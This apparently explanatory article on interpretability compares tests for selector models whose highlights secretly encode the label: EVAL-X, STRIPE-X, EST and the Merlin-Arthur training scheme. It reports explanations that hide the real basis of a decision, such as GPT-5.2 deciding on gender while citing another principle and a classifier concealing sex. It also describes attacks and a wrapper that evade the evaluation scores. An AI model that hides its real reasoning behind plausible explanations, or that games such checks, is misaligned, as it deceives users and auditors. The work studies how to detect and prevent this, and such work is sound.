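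For each of the 18 models, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the observers' errors. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly when given the explanation. The smallest models had the highest rates of highly misleading explanations, while the leading models were mostly between 6% and 9%.

One of the misleading cases resembles the dominant selector in the film review. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The answer seems to have depended on gender rather than on the more respectable principle in the explanation.

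That pattern was not typical. In the income-prediction task, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations were no more likely to mislead when sex or race changed, but about 1.4 times as likely when education did. They conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the important details and were not hiding bias. Some of the errors may also be noise, since Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer to each question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can answer the same input differently on different runs.

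### How common is it?

The planted highlights and the model that Zheng and colleagues built by hand prove that the failure is possible. The one-pixel digits and the green and violet nodes are stronger evidence that it occurs in trained models, because they came from ordinary training losses and the highlighted content could not have supported the accuracy. The evidence for text models is less complete. The introspective selector comes closest, but its design gives the selector a prediction. The evidence about standard models consists of weak traces, low overlap with human annotations and hand-picked examples.

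Dominant selectors would mislead users most when their highlights look plausible, but this form of the failure has the least evidence. Researchers noticed the highlighted background pixels and full stops because they look wrong. A highlight of "disappointed" looks right and agrees with the annotators, so neither inspection nor F1 would single out the dominant selector that chose it. The known examples of this kind are invented, built by hand or planted with a special loss, so we can't infer from them how often ordinary training produces such a selector.

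Of the ten models that learned their task in the graph experiments, seven had about half or more of their highlights rejected. The researchers had pushed those models towards small highlights, so these results don't show how common the problem is. Results can also vary randomly between training runs. For SMGNN on the coloured graphs, the rejection rate had a standard deviation of 20 points across runs, and Liu and colleagues used a single random seed for all their text experiments.

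Some indirect evidence suggests that text models seldom reach a perfect code. Such a code would not reduce accuracy, yet Jacovi and Goldberg collected results in which Lei and colleagues' model made between 7% and 160% more errors than a comparable classifier given the full text. But these losses could also come from a partial code, or from a selector that signals some classes and highlights real evidence for others, as BASE-X appeared to do with the digits.

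## Which tests detect it, and which miss it?

Accuracy and overlap with human highlights can both be high even when the selector has already determined the prediction, so detecting a dominant selector requires other tests. The 1,000 invented film reviews show how much the results of those tests can differ. The selector uses the country to choose which word to highlight, "disappointed" for Iran and "interesting" for Hawaii. The table compares it with a selector that highlights the country itself.

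| What the selector highlights | Accuracy from the highlight | Accuracy from the complement | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "disappointed" or "interesting", depending on the country | 90% | 90% | −0.69 |
| the country | 90% | 50% | −0.33 |

A sufficiency test compares accuracy from the highlight with accuracy from the full text. Both selectors pass, because both accuracies are 90%. The test adds little here, since a select-predict model's accuracy is already its accuracy from the highlights. Any code that conveys the selector's whole decision will pass.

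A complement test trains a new classifier on the words that the selector left out. The selector that hides the country leaves it in the complement, so the new classifier is right 90% of the time, and the developer learns that the highlight left out all the evidence. The other selector's complement contains only words that occur in every review, so accuracy falls to 50%.

EVAL-X, the test that Jethani and colleagues proposed, measures how probable the correct label is given only the selected words, regardless of why the selector chose them. The score is the average natural logarithm of this probability, so zero would mean complete certainty about the correct label every time. Half of the reviews that contain "disappointed" are negative, and the same is true of "interesting", so the probability is always 0.5 and the score is ln 0.5 = −0.69, the same as for guessing. For the country, the score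 is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.33.

### When the complement contains no evidence

The complement test detects the film model because the evidence is still in the complement. In marginal encoding, the evidence is in the highlight and only the control-flow input is missing. In the three-bit example, that input is c, and the label usually follows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0.

| What the selector shows | Does it encode? | Accuracy from the highlight | Accuracy from the complement |
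|---|---|---|---|
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | yes | 90% | 50% |
| c, with a if c = 1 or b if c = 0 | no | 90% | 50% |
| always a | no | 70% | 70% |
| always c | no | 50% | 70% |

The selector that hides c gets the same results as the one that shows it. Its complement consists of c and the bit that doesn't matter for that input, which together reveal nothing about the label. This selector also does better on both tests than "always a", which doesn't encode. A developer who relied on these tests would therefore choose a selector that encodes over one that doesn't.

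Puli and colleagues prove that two published evaluations fail in this way. One is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which masks the highlighted features and then trains and tests a new model on the rest. The other, which they call FRESH after the paper by Jain and colleagues, deletes the highlighted features instead of masking them. It differs from the FRESH training method, in which a predictor learns from the highlights. Both evaluations give their best score when the remaining features carry no information about the label, which is the case for both the selector that hides c and a selector that highlights the entire input.

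The name ROAR can cause confusion, because Jethani and colleagues describe it as retraining a model on the highlights themselves, while Hsia and colleagues list "remove and retrain" and "keep-and-retrain" as separate procedures. Retraining on the highlights is even less useful for detecting encoding, since the new model can learn the selector's code. In the film example, the new model would be right 90% of the time.

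Masking, unlike deletion, can also make the complement test reject a good highlight. If the label is whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, masking the highlighted object leaves a hole on the same side, and a new model can predict the label from the hole. Repetition can cause a false alarm too. If a review calls the soup "cold", "bland" and "inedible" and the selector shows one of these words, a new model can still predict the label from the other two, even though the selector may have hidden nothing that matters.

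The ERASER scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness don't require a new classifier, because they run the existing model on the highlight and on its complement. This creates another weakness, since these fragments look different from ordinary texts and a model can behave differently on them. Hsia and colleagues exploited this with a wrapper that detects which kind of input it has received. It returns the original model's output for a full review, but gives the label a probability of 1 for a highlight and 0 for a complement.

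On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness score of highlights chosen by attention weight from 0.18 to 0.89. For words picked at random, the score rose from 0.01 to 0.65, which is higher than any of the ordinary methods achieved without the wrapper. Accuracy on full reviews stayed the same. The wrapper is a deliberate trick, but a similar problem affects select-predict models built without such a trick. Their predictors train only on highlights, so a developer who feeds them a complement has no reason to expect a meaningful output.

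### Scoring the selected values alone

EVAL-X needs a model that can predict the label from any part of the input without learning the habits of a particular selector. Jethani and colleagues obtain one by training on random parts. For each training example, they toss a fair coin for every feature, mask the features that come up tails, and train the evaluator to predict the label from the rest. With r as the random mask and q as the evaluator's probability, training maximises

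average over examples (x, y) and random masks r of log q(y | r ⊙ x).

The coin tosses don't depend on the text, so the pattern of blanks carries no information about the label, and the evaluator can only learn from the visible values. With enough data and a flexible enough network, it learns P(Y | xᵥ = a), the probability of the label given those values, for every possible part v. Jethani and colleagues compared the evaluator with separate models trained for each subset of features and got similar results.

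Large inputs make this harder. In a text of 100 words, a random mask leaves about 50 visible, and masks that leave ten or fewer almost never occur. A highlight of ten words is therefore unlike anything in the evaluator's training data, and a poor score might reflect the lack of similar training examples.

A poor score doesn't prove encoding either. A selector that always highlights "The" would also score −0.69, but its predictor would do no better than the evaluator. Encoding shows up in the gap between the two, because only the predictor can learn from the selector's choice. If both learn perfectly, the gap between their average log-probabilities is zero exactly when the selector does not encode. In the film example, the predictor scores −0.33 and the evaluator −0.69.

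In practice, researchers often compare accuracies instead, as in the earlier experiment with L2X's one-pixel highlights. Hsia and colleagues showed that this test is easy to evade. They counted a code as detected by EVAL-X if the evaluator's accuracy was more than ten points below the model's. They then tried to encode the output of an ordinary film-review classifier without EVAL-X detecting it.

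The table shows how their word-count selector did. The classifier itself was right 92.5% of the time.

| Words highlighted | Evaluator's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 50 | 91.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

The selector goes undetected at ten words or more. The three reviews about a film and the reviewer's day illustrate why. An evaluator given only "terrible" in fourth place predicts "negative", the more common label, and the selector highlights that word only when it has already classified the film review as negative. The evaluator is therefore always right, even when "terrible" describes the day.

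Hsia and colleagues' other method attacks the evaluator directly. If the selector's designer has a copy of the evaluator, the selector can search the text for a single word that makes the evaluator output the desired label. Without a copy, the designer can train imitations on the same data. When the selector used a majority vote among four imitations, the evaluator's accuracy from a single word was 84.0%, against 89.0% for the model. With ten words, it was 80.0% against 92.5%, a gap the test would have flagged, but with 100 words the gap was only 1.5 points.

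Hsia and colleagues conclude that EVAL-X fails at the task it was designed for. That is fair for the single-word attack, which exploits the evaluator's quirks, but less clearly so for the word counts. Fifty words that strongly suggest a negative review are real evidence that the review is negative, and a test of the selected values should give them a good score. But that score can't establish that the classifier relied on those words.

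### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues respond to this critique by distinguishing two properties a developer might want in a score. A score *weakly detects* encoding if the highlights with the best possible score never encode. It *strongly detects* encoding if every selector that does not encode scores higher than every selector that does. Weak detection is enough for a developer who can search freely for the best highlights, but comparing two imperfect selectors requires strong detection.

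Their Theorem 1 states that EVAL-X weakly detects encoding. The best possible score is the full input's score, −H(Y|X), with entropy in natural-log units (nats). A selector falls short of this by the average divergence between the label's distribution given the full input and its distribution given the selected values. At the optimum this divergence is zero, so the selected values contain all the information about the label that the full input does. The selector's choice depends only on the input, so it can't add any information, and the selector therefore does not encode.

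The theorem's guarantee holds only at the optimum, and a limit on highlight length often prevents selectors from reaching it. In the three-bit example, reaching the optimum requires two bits per highlight. The table gives the same four selectors' scores, along with STRIPE-X, the alternative that Puli and colleagues propose.

| What the selector shows | Does it encode? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X with a weight of 20 |
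|---|---|---|---|
| c, with a if c = 1 or b if c = 0 | no | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| always a | no | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| always c | no | −0.69 | −0.69 |

If the limit is one bit, no selector scores higher on EVAL-X than the one that hides c. Searching for the best one-bit highlights could therefore produce an encoding selector. This matters for REAL-X, which trains its selector against an evaluator of this kind.

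The score of −0.44 also shows why accuracy is a poor substitute for log-probability. When the highlight is a = 1, the evaluator gives the label 1 a probability of 0.7, although the label is 1 in 90% of the cases where the selector shows this highlight. Because that probability is too low, the score is 0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 = −0.44, below the −0.33 of the selector that shows c. The evaluator's accuracy is still 90%, the same as with the full input, so comparing accuracies would not reveal the problem.

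Puli and colleagues confirmed this on simulated data. When they replaced log-probability with accuracy or with AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, several encoding selectors tied with the best possible highlights, so these versions of EVAL-X fail even at weak detection. Hsia and colleagues used accuracy and AUROC in their attacks, so we can't tell from their results how well the log-probability version would have performed.

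STRIPE-X subtracts a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × ENCODE-METER.

ENCODE-METER measures how much the selector's choice reveals about the label beyond the selected values, and the weight α sets the size of the penalty. A selector that doesn't encode has no penalty, and its score can't fall below −H(Y), the score for guessing from the overall frequency of each label, because knowing the selected values never makes an ideal evaluator worse on average. Any score below −H(Y) is therefore a sign of encoding. For two equally common labels, −H(Y) is −0.69.

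Theorem 2 states that for any encoding selector and any non-encoding one, STRIPE-X ranks the non-encoding selector higher once α is large enough. The proof uses the floor. An encoding selector's EVAL-X score can't exceed −H(Y|X), so a penalty greater than H(Y) − H(Y|X), the mutual information between input and label, is sure to push it below −H(Y). The weight must therefore exceed

α* = I(Y;X) / ENCODE-METER.

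For the selector that hides c, this is 0.37 / 0.10, or about 3.6.

The required weight α depends on how strongly the selector encodes, and the theorem gives no single value that works for every selector. Suppose the selector shows c except on one random input in a thousand. It still encodes under the definition, but its ENCODE-METER is so small that α would have to be in the millions to guarantee a score below the floor. Few developers would mind this selector, but it means that STRIPE-X at any fixed weight falls short of strong detection as defined, and a score above the floor can't rule out encoding.

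### The cats-and-dogs experiment

To test the scores on real images, Puli and colleagues divided each picture into four patches. The two on the left were blue or red, and the two on the right each showed a cat or a dog. The upper animal determined the label if the colour was blue, and the lower one did if it was red. They compared two non-encoding selectors with one selector of each encoding type. ROAR's score here is the loss of a model trained on the complement, so higher is better in every column, and 0.69 means that the complement carries no information about the label.

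| What the selector shows | Does it encode? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the colour and the animal it points to | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| always the lower animal | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| one colour patch for "dog", the other for "cat" | yes (position-based) | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| the patch that best supports the predicted label | yes (prediction-based) | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
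| the animal that the colour points to, without the colour | yes (marginal) | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

Of the three encoding selectors, ROAR detects only the position code, which leaves both animals in the complement. It gives the other two the same score as the best highlights. EVAL-X scores those two below the best highlights but above the selector that always shows the lower animal. STRIPE-X scores all three encoding selectors below the floor of −0.69.

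These scores also show that the estimates are rough. Colour and animal together determine the label, so a perfect evaluator would give the best highlights a score of 0, but the trained one gave them −0.34. A penalty with weight 20 lowered the marginal selector's score by 0.46, which puts its estimated ENCODE-METER at about 0.02 nats. The way the researchers generated the labels implies about 0.22 nats, roughly ten times as much. The classifiers that estimated the penalty therefore missed most of the encoding.

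The large weight made up for this. With the same estimates, a weight below about 9 would have left the marginal selector above the one that always shows the lower animal. But a large weight also magnifies errors in the other direction, and Puli and colleagues warn that it can give a bad score to a selector that doesn't encode. They chose 20 because it separated selectors they already knew to be encoding from those they knew were not. A developer with an unfamiliar model would have to build similar test cases before choosing a weight.

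Errors in the evaluator can blur the scores, and they can also reward a selector for encoding the label in its choice of input. In another example from the same paper, the label depends on two bits, and two other inputs are pure noise. A badly trained evaluator gives label 1 a probability of 1 when it sees only the first noise input, and gives label 0 a probability of 1 when it sees only the second. A selector that computes the label and shows the matching noise input then gets a perfect score of 0, because the evaluator's errors happen to match the selector's code, which the evaluator was supposed to have no information about. The single-word attack by Hsia and colleagues searches for errors of this sort.

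### Changing the input and rerunning the model

The tests so far examine what information the highlight carries about the label. A developer can also keep the highlighted content, change something else in the input and run the whole model again, including the selector. If the output changes, the highlight left out something that the decision depended on. For example, suppose the selector picks "disappointed" in a review that names Iran. When the developer replaces "Iran" with "Hawaii" and keeps "disappointed", the selector picks "interesting" instead, and the model's output changes from negative to positive.

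This test can also catch the dominant selector that ENCODE-METER misses in the case where "disappointed" occurs in every Iran review and no others. The altered review combines "disappointed" with "Hawaii", which never occur together in the data, and only an unnatural input like this can separate the two clues.

Azzolin and colleagues turn the idea into a score for graph networks, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). Let G be a graph, R its highlight, and f the whole model. EST considers every graph G′ that contains the highlight and lies within the original graph, and records the largest change in the model's output:

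EST(R, G) = max over R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G of d(f(G), f(G′)).

Here d measures the distance between two outputs, and a low score is good. There are far too many such graphs to try them all, so the procedure takes a random sample:

1. Keep all the highlighted nodes, and keep each other node with a probability of one half.
2. Among the edges that remain, keep the highlighted ones and keep each other edge with a probability of one half.
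3. Run the selector and predictor on the reduced graph, and compare the output with the original.
4. Repeat up to a set budget, and report the largest change.

Taking the largest change keeps many harmless deletions from hiding a single revealing one. To reach a yes/no verdict, the researchers reject a highlight if any of 50 reduced graphs changes the prediction or makes the model highly uncertain.

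In one of the graphs with red, blue, green and violet nodes, there are seven red nodes and five blue, so the selector highlights the green node and the predictor outputs "negative". Removing edges can't expose this model, because it only counts nodes. Removing the entire complement doesn't help either, because with no red or blue nodes left, blue is still not in the majority and the model again highlights green. EST removes only some of the nodes, and blue ends up in the majority in about 19% of the random samples, so fifty samples are almost certain to include one where it does.

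Tests that remove the highlight miss this failure. The predictor relies on the green node, so its output changes when the node is removed, which makes the node look important. Azzolin and colleagues show that a green highlight can pass both this kind of test and a complement-removal test.

### A benchmark of known-bad explanations

Researchers had mostly validated such tests by checking whether they agreed with human highlights or gave worse scores to more heavily randomised ones. Azzolin and colleagues instead used highlights from the twelve graph models that they had trained to output irrelevant ones. A good test should reject nearly all of them. The table shows the percentage that each test rejected, as a range over three models.

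| Dataset | Remove the complement | Remove edges from the complement | Swap in another graph's complement | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 12–32 | 0–11 | 0–3 | 48–49 |
| Digits | 65–93 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Molecules | 21–70 | 70–75 | 99 | 94–97 |
| Film reviews | 8–51 | 4–14 | 7–14 | 49–62 |

In some rows, the older tests rejected almost none of the highlights, while EST never rejected fewer than 48%. EST still accepted about half of the bad highlights on the coloured graphs and many on the film reviews, partly because of its limited budget. In a graph with 70 red nodes and 30 blue, a random sample has a blue majority about once in 60,000 tries, so a budget of 50 will nearly always miss it. When Azzolin and colleagues increased the budget for one model on the coloured graphs, EST's rejection rate rose to about 65%, while the other tests stayed at about 17% or lower.

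A test could also score well on this benchmark by rejecting every highlight. To check for this, the researchers trained models to highlight all the evidence, such as every red node in a graph with a red majority, or a digit and its surroundings. EST rejected between 1% and 7% of these highlights. The swap test rejected between 35% and 93%, so its high scores on digits and molecules are weak evidence that it can tell bad highlights from good ones.

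The swap test can give the wrong result because it can add new evidence. Suppose a graph has three red nodes, all highlighted, and two blue ones. If its new complement comes from a much larger graph and contains 20 blue nodes, blue becomes the majority, and the model is right to change its answer. EST avoids this problem because it only deletes parts of the input.

Highlights that look right are the hardest case for any test. Azzolin and colleagues trained two models to highlight only the handwritten digit while also relying on coloured corner patches. These models are the benchmark's closest match to the dominant selector in the film review. EST rejected 51% of one model's highlights and 54% of the other's, missing almost half overall, though the first figure varied by 25 points between training runs. Removing the whole complement rejected 51% and 45%, and removing edges rejected 0% and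 16%.

Deletion can miss the problem in some of the film model's reviews. When EST deletes "Iran", the selector has no country to read and must use a default highlight. If the default is "disappointed", the output stays negative and every Iran review passes. The Hawaii reviews would fail, because deleting "Hawaii" switches the highlight from "interesting" to "disappointed". EST would reject about half of the highlights, although the model hides the country in all of them. A developer should therefore look at the rejection rate over many inputs, since one accepted highlight is weak evidence that the model is sound.

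Testing with altered inputs causes some false alarms. Azzolin and colleagues accept them because they would rather reject some good explanations than let a bad one deceive a user. They also point out that an auditor without access to the model's internals or the data can't tell whether a prediction changed because the altered graph was unnatural or because it lacked something the model relies on.

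EST can't detect padding. A highlight that contains the real evidence along with irrelevant material will pass, and so will one that covers the whole input. The code from Zheng and colleagues that hides its cue among all the relevant phrases would pass for the same reason. The evidence stays in place whatever EST deletes, so the selector makes the same decision and sends the same cue.

EVAL-X and STRIPE-X would be hard to use instead of EST on these graphs. Azzolin and colleagues explain that random deletion can change the correct answer when the task is to count nodes. An evaluator trained on a graph that has lost most of its blue nodes but is still labeled "more blue than red" learns from contradictory examples.

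### The tests side by side

| Test | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses or wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | accuracy from the highlight and from the full text | highlights that lose information | any code that conveys the whole decision |
| Mask-only probe | masks and the model's decisions | codes based on position or length | choices that are informative only alongside the selected values; wrongly rejects masks that follow the position of real evidence |
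| Complement test, including ROAR | labelled data and a new classifier | highlights that leave the evidence behind | hidden control-flow inputs; wrongly rejects highlights when the text repeats its evidence |
| EVAL-X with accuracy | labelled data and an evaluator trained on random subsets | highlights whose content is irrelevant | words chosen to match a decision already made; hidden control-flow inputs |
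| EVAL-X with log-probability | the same | encoding, when compared with the predictor's own score | encoding, when used alone to rank imperfect selectors; errors in the evaluator |
| STRIPE-X | an evaluator, a classifier that predicts the selector's choice, and a weight | all three types of encoding, if the estimates are good | weak encoding; dominant selectors whose choice follows from the highlighted content |
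| EST | the ability to rerun the whole model on altered inputs | decisions that depend on something outside the highlight | padded highlights and rare changes; wrongly rejects some sound highlights because the altered inputs are unnatural |

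## Can training be changed to prevent it?

Two features of training let a selector use its highlights as a code. The loss doesn't penalise the selector for leaving the real evidence in the complement, and the predictor can learn whatever the selector's choices stand for. Some remedies address the first by adding an opponent that exploits poor highlights. Others address the second by limiting what the predictor can learn from the selector.

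### An opponent that reads the complement

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* sets up a "three-player game" by adding a third network, the complement predictor, which predicts the label from the words the selector left out. The selector is trained to keep the ordinary predictor accurate while making the complement predictor fail.

Each predictor minimises its own cross-entropy loss. If L_p is the predictor's loss and L_c is the complement predictor's loss, the selector minimises

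L_p + λ · max(L_p − L_c + h, 0) + penalties for length and fragmentation.

The middle term falls to zero once the complement predictor's loss exceeds the predictor's by the margin h. Suppose h is 0.5 bits in the example of the 1,000 film reviews. If the selector hides the country and highlights "disappointed" or "interesting", both losses are 0.47 bits and the middle term is 0.5. If it highlights the country, the complement predictor can only guess, so its loss rises to 1 bit and the middle term falls to zero. The selector therefore does better in this game by highlighting the country.

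The paper proves that a selector minimises every part of this objective if its highlights are sufficient, comprehensive and compact. But in the three-bit example, the selector that hides c meets all three conditions and still encodes.

Zheng and colleagues' objection applies here too: a selector can highlight all the relevant phrases and also add a cue. The length penalty starts only above a set number of words, so the added cue is not penalized if the highlight stays below that limit.

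*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes a code in which the word "The" signals to the predictor that a review contains a negation. The four invented reviews below illustrate a version of this code.

| Review | Label | Highlight | Complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was good | positive | good | The film was |
| The film was bad | negative | bad | The film was |
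| The film was not good | negative | The, good | film was not |
| The film was not bad | positive | The, bad | film was not |

The predictor can get all four right by reversing the meaning of the adjective whenever it receives "The". The complement predictor can only guess, because each complement occurs once with each label. Yet the highlighted words by themselves carry no information about the label, since "The" and "good" each appear in one positive and one negative review. Wäldchen and colleagues don't think this is very likely to happen in practice, but the example rules out a general guarantee for the three-player game.

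The game made the most difference to the introspective selector. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* warns that giving a selector the predicted label makes degeneration worse and treats the opponent as essential in that case. The table shows accuracy before and after adding the opponent.

| Task | Selector | Accuracy from the highlight | Accuracy from the complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | standard | 81.4% → 82.9% | 74.6% → 73.2% |
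| Beer appearance | introspective | 87.0% → 85.3% | 85.8% → 73.6% |
| Relations between words | standard | 73.5% → 75.0% | 36.8% → 30.9% |
| Relations between words | introspective | 75.2% → 76.2% | 56.6% → 29.1% |

The introspective selector left much less evidence behind after the change, but the size of the drop is uncertain. The "before" figures come from a classifier trained separately on the complement. The "after" figures appear to come from the opponent, which had to learn while the selector kept changing, so a newly trained classifier might have found more evidence.

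On full beer reviews, the opponent also raised the share of the words the introspective selector chose that fell within the annotators' passages, from 68.4% to 85.7%. The standard selector's share rose only from 86.1% to 86.5%.

Two people also tried to identify the sentiment of reviews with the highlights masked. They were right 63.5% of the time when the standard model's highlights were masked and 58.0% when the introspective three-player model's were. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so some evidence remained in both cases.

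The three-player game works less well when a text repeats its evidence. In a task of matching similar questions from a technical forum, the introspective three-player model's highlights had a ranking score of 48.6, and the remaining words had 48.4. The paper suggests that the questions contained too many informative words to fit into the highlight.

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, a later comparison, also found that the three-player game brought little benefit to the standard selector. On beer reviews, the game's F1 scores against human highlights were 68.2 for appearance, 66.7 for smell and 50.3 for palate, compared with 72.8, 65.9 and 51.0 for the standard model. The game did better on film reviews, with 28.0 against 24.1. These scores measure agreement with people, whereas the complement accuracies above directly test for one form of encoding, the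 kind that leaves evidence outside the highlight.

### A rival that can copy a code

An opponent can also select its own highlights. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) train a model to find evidence for each class separately, so that a user can see both the pros and the cons in a review.

For the negative class, one selector highlights parts of negative reviews and a rival highlights parts of positive ones. A third network, the discriminator, receives a highlight and estimates the probability d that it came from a negative review. It learns by maximising

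P(negative) · average of log d(highlight from a negative review) + P(positive) · average of log(1 − d(highlight from a positive review)).

Both selectors are trained to make d high, so the first needs to select text that the second can't find in positive reviews. Another three networks are trained in the same way for the positive class.

This removes the incentive for simple codes. If the first selector always highlights a full stop, the rival can do the same, and the discriminator gets no information from the highlight. In the film example, "disappointed" also fails because every review contains it. "Iran" works better because it occurs in 90% of the negative reviews but only 10% of the positive ones, so the rival can seldom copy it.

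Chang and colleagues prove a general version of this for texts treated as unordered collections of words. The rival's best strategy is to show each word as often as the first selector does, up to the rate at which the word occurs in the rival's own reviews. Uninformative words occur equally often in both classes, so the rival can always show them as often as the first selector does. The first selector does best by showing words that are more common in its own class.

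The proof assumes that words occur independently of one another within each class and that each selector picks words independently. Real text violates the first assumption, and a network that reads the whole text can easily violate the second. Wäldchen and colleagues add that selecting words without context rarely gives useful explanations, and that Chang and colleagues drop this restriction in their experiments. The theory also doesn't estimate how informative the highlights will be when the networks play imperfectly.

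In one beer review, the trained model highlighted "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention" as favourable and "really light body like water" as unfavourable. A user who sees both can at least weigh them against each other, which a single highlight for the predicted label wouldn't allow.

The researchers compared the highlights for the correct class with human annotations. On Amazon reviews, the F1 score was higher than the standard model's for both books (43.6 versus 29.5) and electronics (46.4 versus 31.3). On beer reviews, it was higher for appearance (59.9 versus 56.2) and palate (50.9 versus 47.5), but lower for smell (40.1 versus 57.3). They attribute the lower smell score partly to annotations that mix praise and criticism, which a highlight for only one class can't fully match.

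They also showed highlights to crowd workers, who guessed the sentiment and, for beer and hotel reviews, the aspect. The new method did best in most cases. But neither evaluation tests for encoding. A worker who sees "disappointed" will correctly guess "negative" even if the selector based its decision on the country.

### A hostile selector

Wäldchen and colleagues replace the assumption of independent words with conditions on how well the selectors and predictor perform. Their design is named after the Merlin-Arthur protocol in complexity theory, in which a verifier checks evidence from a prover it doesn't trust. The predictor, Arthur, receives a highlight from one of two selectors. Merlin picks a highlight that should lead Arthur to the correct class, and Morgana picks one that should lead him to the wrong class. Arthur isn't told which selector sent the highlight, and he can answer "Don't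 know".

Suppose the task is to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and every picture contains both sea and sky. Merlin could highlight the sea for boats and the sky for islands. But once Arthur has learned this code, Morgana can highlight the sky in a picture of a boat and make him answer "island". Arthur's best response to either sea or sky is therefore "Don't know". Merlin then has to show something that Morgana can't find in pictures of the other class, such as the boat itself.

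Arthur minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

(1 − γ) · [−log P(correct class | Merlin's highlight)] + γ · [−log P(correct class or "Don't know" | Morgana's highlight)].

Merlin is trained to reduce the first loss and Morgana to increase the second. The weight γ sets how strongly Arthur's training penalizes being fooled by Morgana.

Two error rates, ε_c and ε_s, measure the result, and a developer can estimate both on test data. **Completeness** is at least 1 − ε_c if Arthur correctly classifies at least that share of the inputs in each class from Merlin's highlights. **Soundness** is at least 1 − ε_s if Morgana makes him choose the wrong class for at most a share ε_s of the inputs in each class.

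### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee concerns the average precision of Merlin's highlights. Among all inputs that have the highlighted content in the same places, precision is the share that belong to the same class as the original input. This measure ignores what Merlin selected in the other inputs, so encoding the class in the choice of highlight doesn't raise precision. In the film example, the precision of "disappointed" is 50%, although a predictor trained with the selector is right 90% of the time.

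For two classes, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B).

B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller one. The relative success rate, α, compares Morgana's success rate with Merlin's on inputs that contain the features Merlin uses. If Morgana is weak, Arthur may look sound only because Morgana has missed ways to fool him.

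The asymmetric feature correlation, κ, measures how far a set of features can be spread over many inputs in one class but concentrated in a few inputs in the other. In an example with 14 pictures, one class has six pictures that each show a different fish, plus one picture with six fruits. The other class has six pictures that each show a different fruit, plus one with all six fish.

Merlin can highlight a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This works for 12 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can fool Arthur only on the two crowded ones. But each fish appears in one picture of each class, so its precision is 50%. Here κ is 6, and the formula guarantees a precision of only about 36%, which is correct but not useful for judging these highlights.

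The table shows how quickly the guarantee weakens when the two classes are equally common and both error rates are 5%.

| κ/α | Guaranteed average precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 6 | 71% |
| 20 | 44% |

The main difficulty is that developers can measure the error rates but usually not κ or α. The number of possible features in an input sets an upper limit on κ, but that number grows exponentially with image size if any set of pixels counts as a feature. The researchers suspect, but have not proved, that finding a set of features with a high κ would be hard for Merlin in practice.

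For small tables, a developer can at least make Morgana as strong as possible by trying every selection. With 14 columns, there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven.

High precision would also limit encoding, although neither paper shows this and I infer it from comparing their definitions. The selector's choice can't reveal more about the label than the highlighted content leaves uncertain. With two classes, ENCODE-METER can be at most 0.47 bits at an average precision of 90%, and at most 0.08 bits at 99%.

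This still doesn't establish how the selector made its decision. In the training algorithm, both selectors receive the correct label along with the input, so Merlin can select evidence for an answer it has already been given. The guarantee concerns the quality of that evidence. If "disappointed" occurred only in reviews that name Iran, it would be as precise as the country's name, and a selector could still base its decision on the country's name and highlight "disappointed".

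### Trying to hide discrimination

Wäldchen and colleagues also tested a case much like the film example, in which a selector has a reason to conceal the real basis of a decision. They trained a classifier on census records to accept only men, with one column of the table as the highlight. They then penalised Merlin for showing the column "sex".

When training ignored soundness, a penalty for showing the sex column led Merlin to hide it and encode sex through other columns, showing education for men and working hours for women. When training aimed for a soundness of at least 90%, the same penalty no longer stopped Merlin from showing the sex column. A much larger penalty did, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the model could no longer discriminate.

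This evidence is unusually direct because the researchers knew what the model was supposed to hide and could check whether it did. They had removed the columns for marital status and family relationship, which strongly correlate with sex. When they left those columns in, Merlin could use them to convey a person's sex. The highlights would then contain real information about sex, but a reader would have to recognise that "husband" reveals it.

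They also checked the guarantee on pairs of handwritten digits, where small highlights recur often enough to estimate precision directly. For instance, one highlight from a 4 also appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s. The guaranteed precision was always below the measured precision, as it should be. It was close for large highlights but much too low for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the two classes.

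Mixed evidence is a harder problem. Suppose a negative review mentions cold soup and kind staff. Morgana can highlight "kind", so Arthur must learn not to answer "positive" when he sees that word. But then he must also doubt it when Merlin highlights it in a favourable review. With short highlights, it may be impossible to achieve both high completeness and high soundness, because the correct answer depends on weighing evidence that doesn't fit in the highlight.

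The method Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025 has the same problem. When their attacker finds a fragment that misleads the predictor, they train the predictor to assign equal probabilities to the classes for that fragment, much like answering "Don't know". The predictor unlearns a code if the fragment is a meaningless full stop, but it learns to disregard evidence if the fragment is real criticism in a favourable review. Liu and colleagues judged the resulting highlights by their overlap with human ones, which doesn't distinguish these cases.

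### From pixels to concepts

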